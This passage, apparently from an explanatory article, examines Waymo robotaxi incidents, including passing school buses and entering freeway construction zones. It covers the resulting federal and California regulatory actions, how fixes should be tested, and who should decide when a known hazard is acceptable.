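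If NHTSA concludes that the car was driving too fast, a test of the fix would have to let the car choose its own speed past double-parked vehicles near several schools that weren't in its training data. Regression tests would check that the fix didn't also make the car drive too slowly past the same schools at midnight.

NHTSA opened its investigation on 28 January, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*. The agency is also examining what the car did after the impact. A remote assistant called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Both federal investigations of the crash appear to still be open. Reuters' November article mentions NHTSA's investigation but reports no outcome, and NTSB had not determined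 a probable cause when it published its preliminary findings in March. NTSB usually works slowly, and Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected its final report on the school buses to take 12 to 24 months.

### Construction zones on freeways

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides in November 2025. In April and May 2026, its cars failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones in Arizona and California. Waymo paused freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). Waymo's recall report described more than a dozen cases of its cars entering closed zones, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026).

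When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, Waymo was still developing a remedy and had restricted freeway driving. The cars returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). On 5 November, three of them drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

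On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the incidents had occurred after Waymo took corrective action. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets but continued testing with safety drivers (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

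The DMV cited incidents in May and November. If there were none in between, the cars drove on roads for about four months after their return without apparent failure before the fault reappeared. That could happen if they met few closures, or only closures like the ones engineers had used to repair the software. Workers arrange cones, barriers, signs and lights differently each time, so a test of the repair needs layouts that engineers didn't use to develop it. The three cars near Burlingame don't count as three independent failures, since they ran similar software and met the same closure.

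To respond correctly to the patrol cars on Interstate 280, a driver has to understand why a police car is weaving slowly across the lanes. Recognising cones better would not help with that. A company that defines the fault as "construction zones" could fix it completely and still have cars that fail to respond to other temporary closures.

Restricting where and when the cars drive to avoid a hazard is a fix that also needs testing. For the recall over flooded roads, NHTSA (2026) reports that Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as an interim remedy, and that every affected car had these changes by 20 April. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. Narrowing the operational design domain works only if the company or the car can tell when conditions fall outside it.

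### Who decides that a known hazard is rare enough

Waymo kept driving during school hours in Austin while it knew its cars sometimes passed stopped school buses. The main argument for continuing to drive is that its cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) notes that analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support Waymo's claim to be safer. If Waymo suspended service, many of its passengers would ride with human drivers instead.

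A rough calculation makes this argument look strong. The district asked for a suspension totaling just over eight hours per school day, or about 17% of the hours in a year. If Waymo drives 10 million miles a year in Austin, spread evenly over the day, and has 0.2 fewer serious-injury crashes per million miles than human drivers, as it estimates, the suspension would cause about one extra such crash every three years.

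The danger from illegally passing school buses is harder to estimate. NHTSA told FOX 7 Austin that other vehicles killed 36 children near school buses from 2014 to 2023, or 3.6 a year. Austin's cameras record about 14,000 illegal passes a year. If the whole country has only 50 times as many, there is about one death per 200,000 passes. At that rate, with 1.5 passes a week during term, Waymo's cars in Austin would kill a child about once every 3,600 years. Even if serious injuries are 100 times as common as deaths, the cars would seriously injure a child about once every 36 years.

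The lack of injuries so far is also almost no evidence that the cars pass buses safely, since a few dozen passes by human drivers would probably have hurt nobody either. The calculation assumes that a Waymo car is as likely as a human to hit a child while passing a bus. The car could be safer, because its sensors continuously scan for pedestrians, or more dangerous, because it may pass when a human would notice children and wait.

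Still, Waymo had options between full service and none during those hours. It could have routed its cars away from bus stops at pick-up times, or required a second remote assistant to confirm that a bus's signals were off. Either measure would have kept most of the service's benefit. Although a good average record supports keeping the service running, it is a poor reason to leave a specific danger in place when a simple precaution would reduce it.

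A reader asked Koopman whether fewer deaths overall would justify robotaxis being worse than humans in some rare cases. He replied that nobody will know the net effect at scale for years, that Waymo overstates its claims, and that society will in practice compare robotaxis with humans one incident at a time. He may be right about how people will react, but a policy that satisfies the public could still leave more people injured.

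At present the company usually decides first, with good reason. It has the recordings and can change or stop its whole fleet within hours. In November, Waymo suspended freeway rides in states that had not ordered it to. But Waymo also loses money when its cars are idle, and it decides on behalf of children who never agreed to the risk.

Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, called the Atlanta incident an "edge case" and said she believed society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi if companies were transparent. By that standard, Waymo should publish how often its cars pass a stopped school bus when they encounter one.

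NHTSA can demand data that outsiders never get, and its decisions apply nationwide. But it doesn't approve driving systems in advance, and it announced its query eleven months after the recall. According to Waymo, the citations had stopped by then.

School districts know where the buses stop, and their students bear the risk. But districts have little reason to consider the injuries that robotaxis prevent elsewhere, and a company could face different rules in every district. The Austin district had no power to set such rules and could only make requests.

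California's DMV acted six days after the Burlingame incident and required Waymo to prove that its cars are fit to return. A state regulator may be too cautious, because people will blame it for a robotaxi crash but not for crashes by the human drivers who replace robotaxis. Still, it seems the best placed of the four to decide when a restriction should end, because it can withhold permission and earns nothing from fares.

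The DMV should set the standard before it sees the results. It wants evidence of "effective corrective actions", but that phrase doesn't specify a failure rate. If Waymo's cars avoided 59 randomly chosen closures that its engineers had never used, the DMV could be 95% confident that they would enter fewer than one in 20 closures of that kind.
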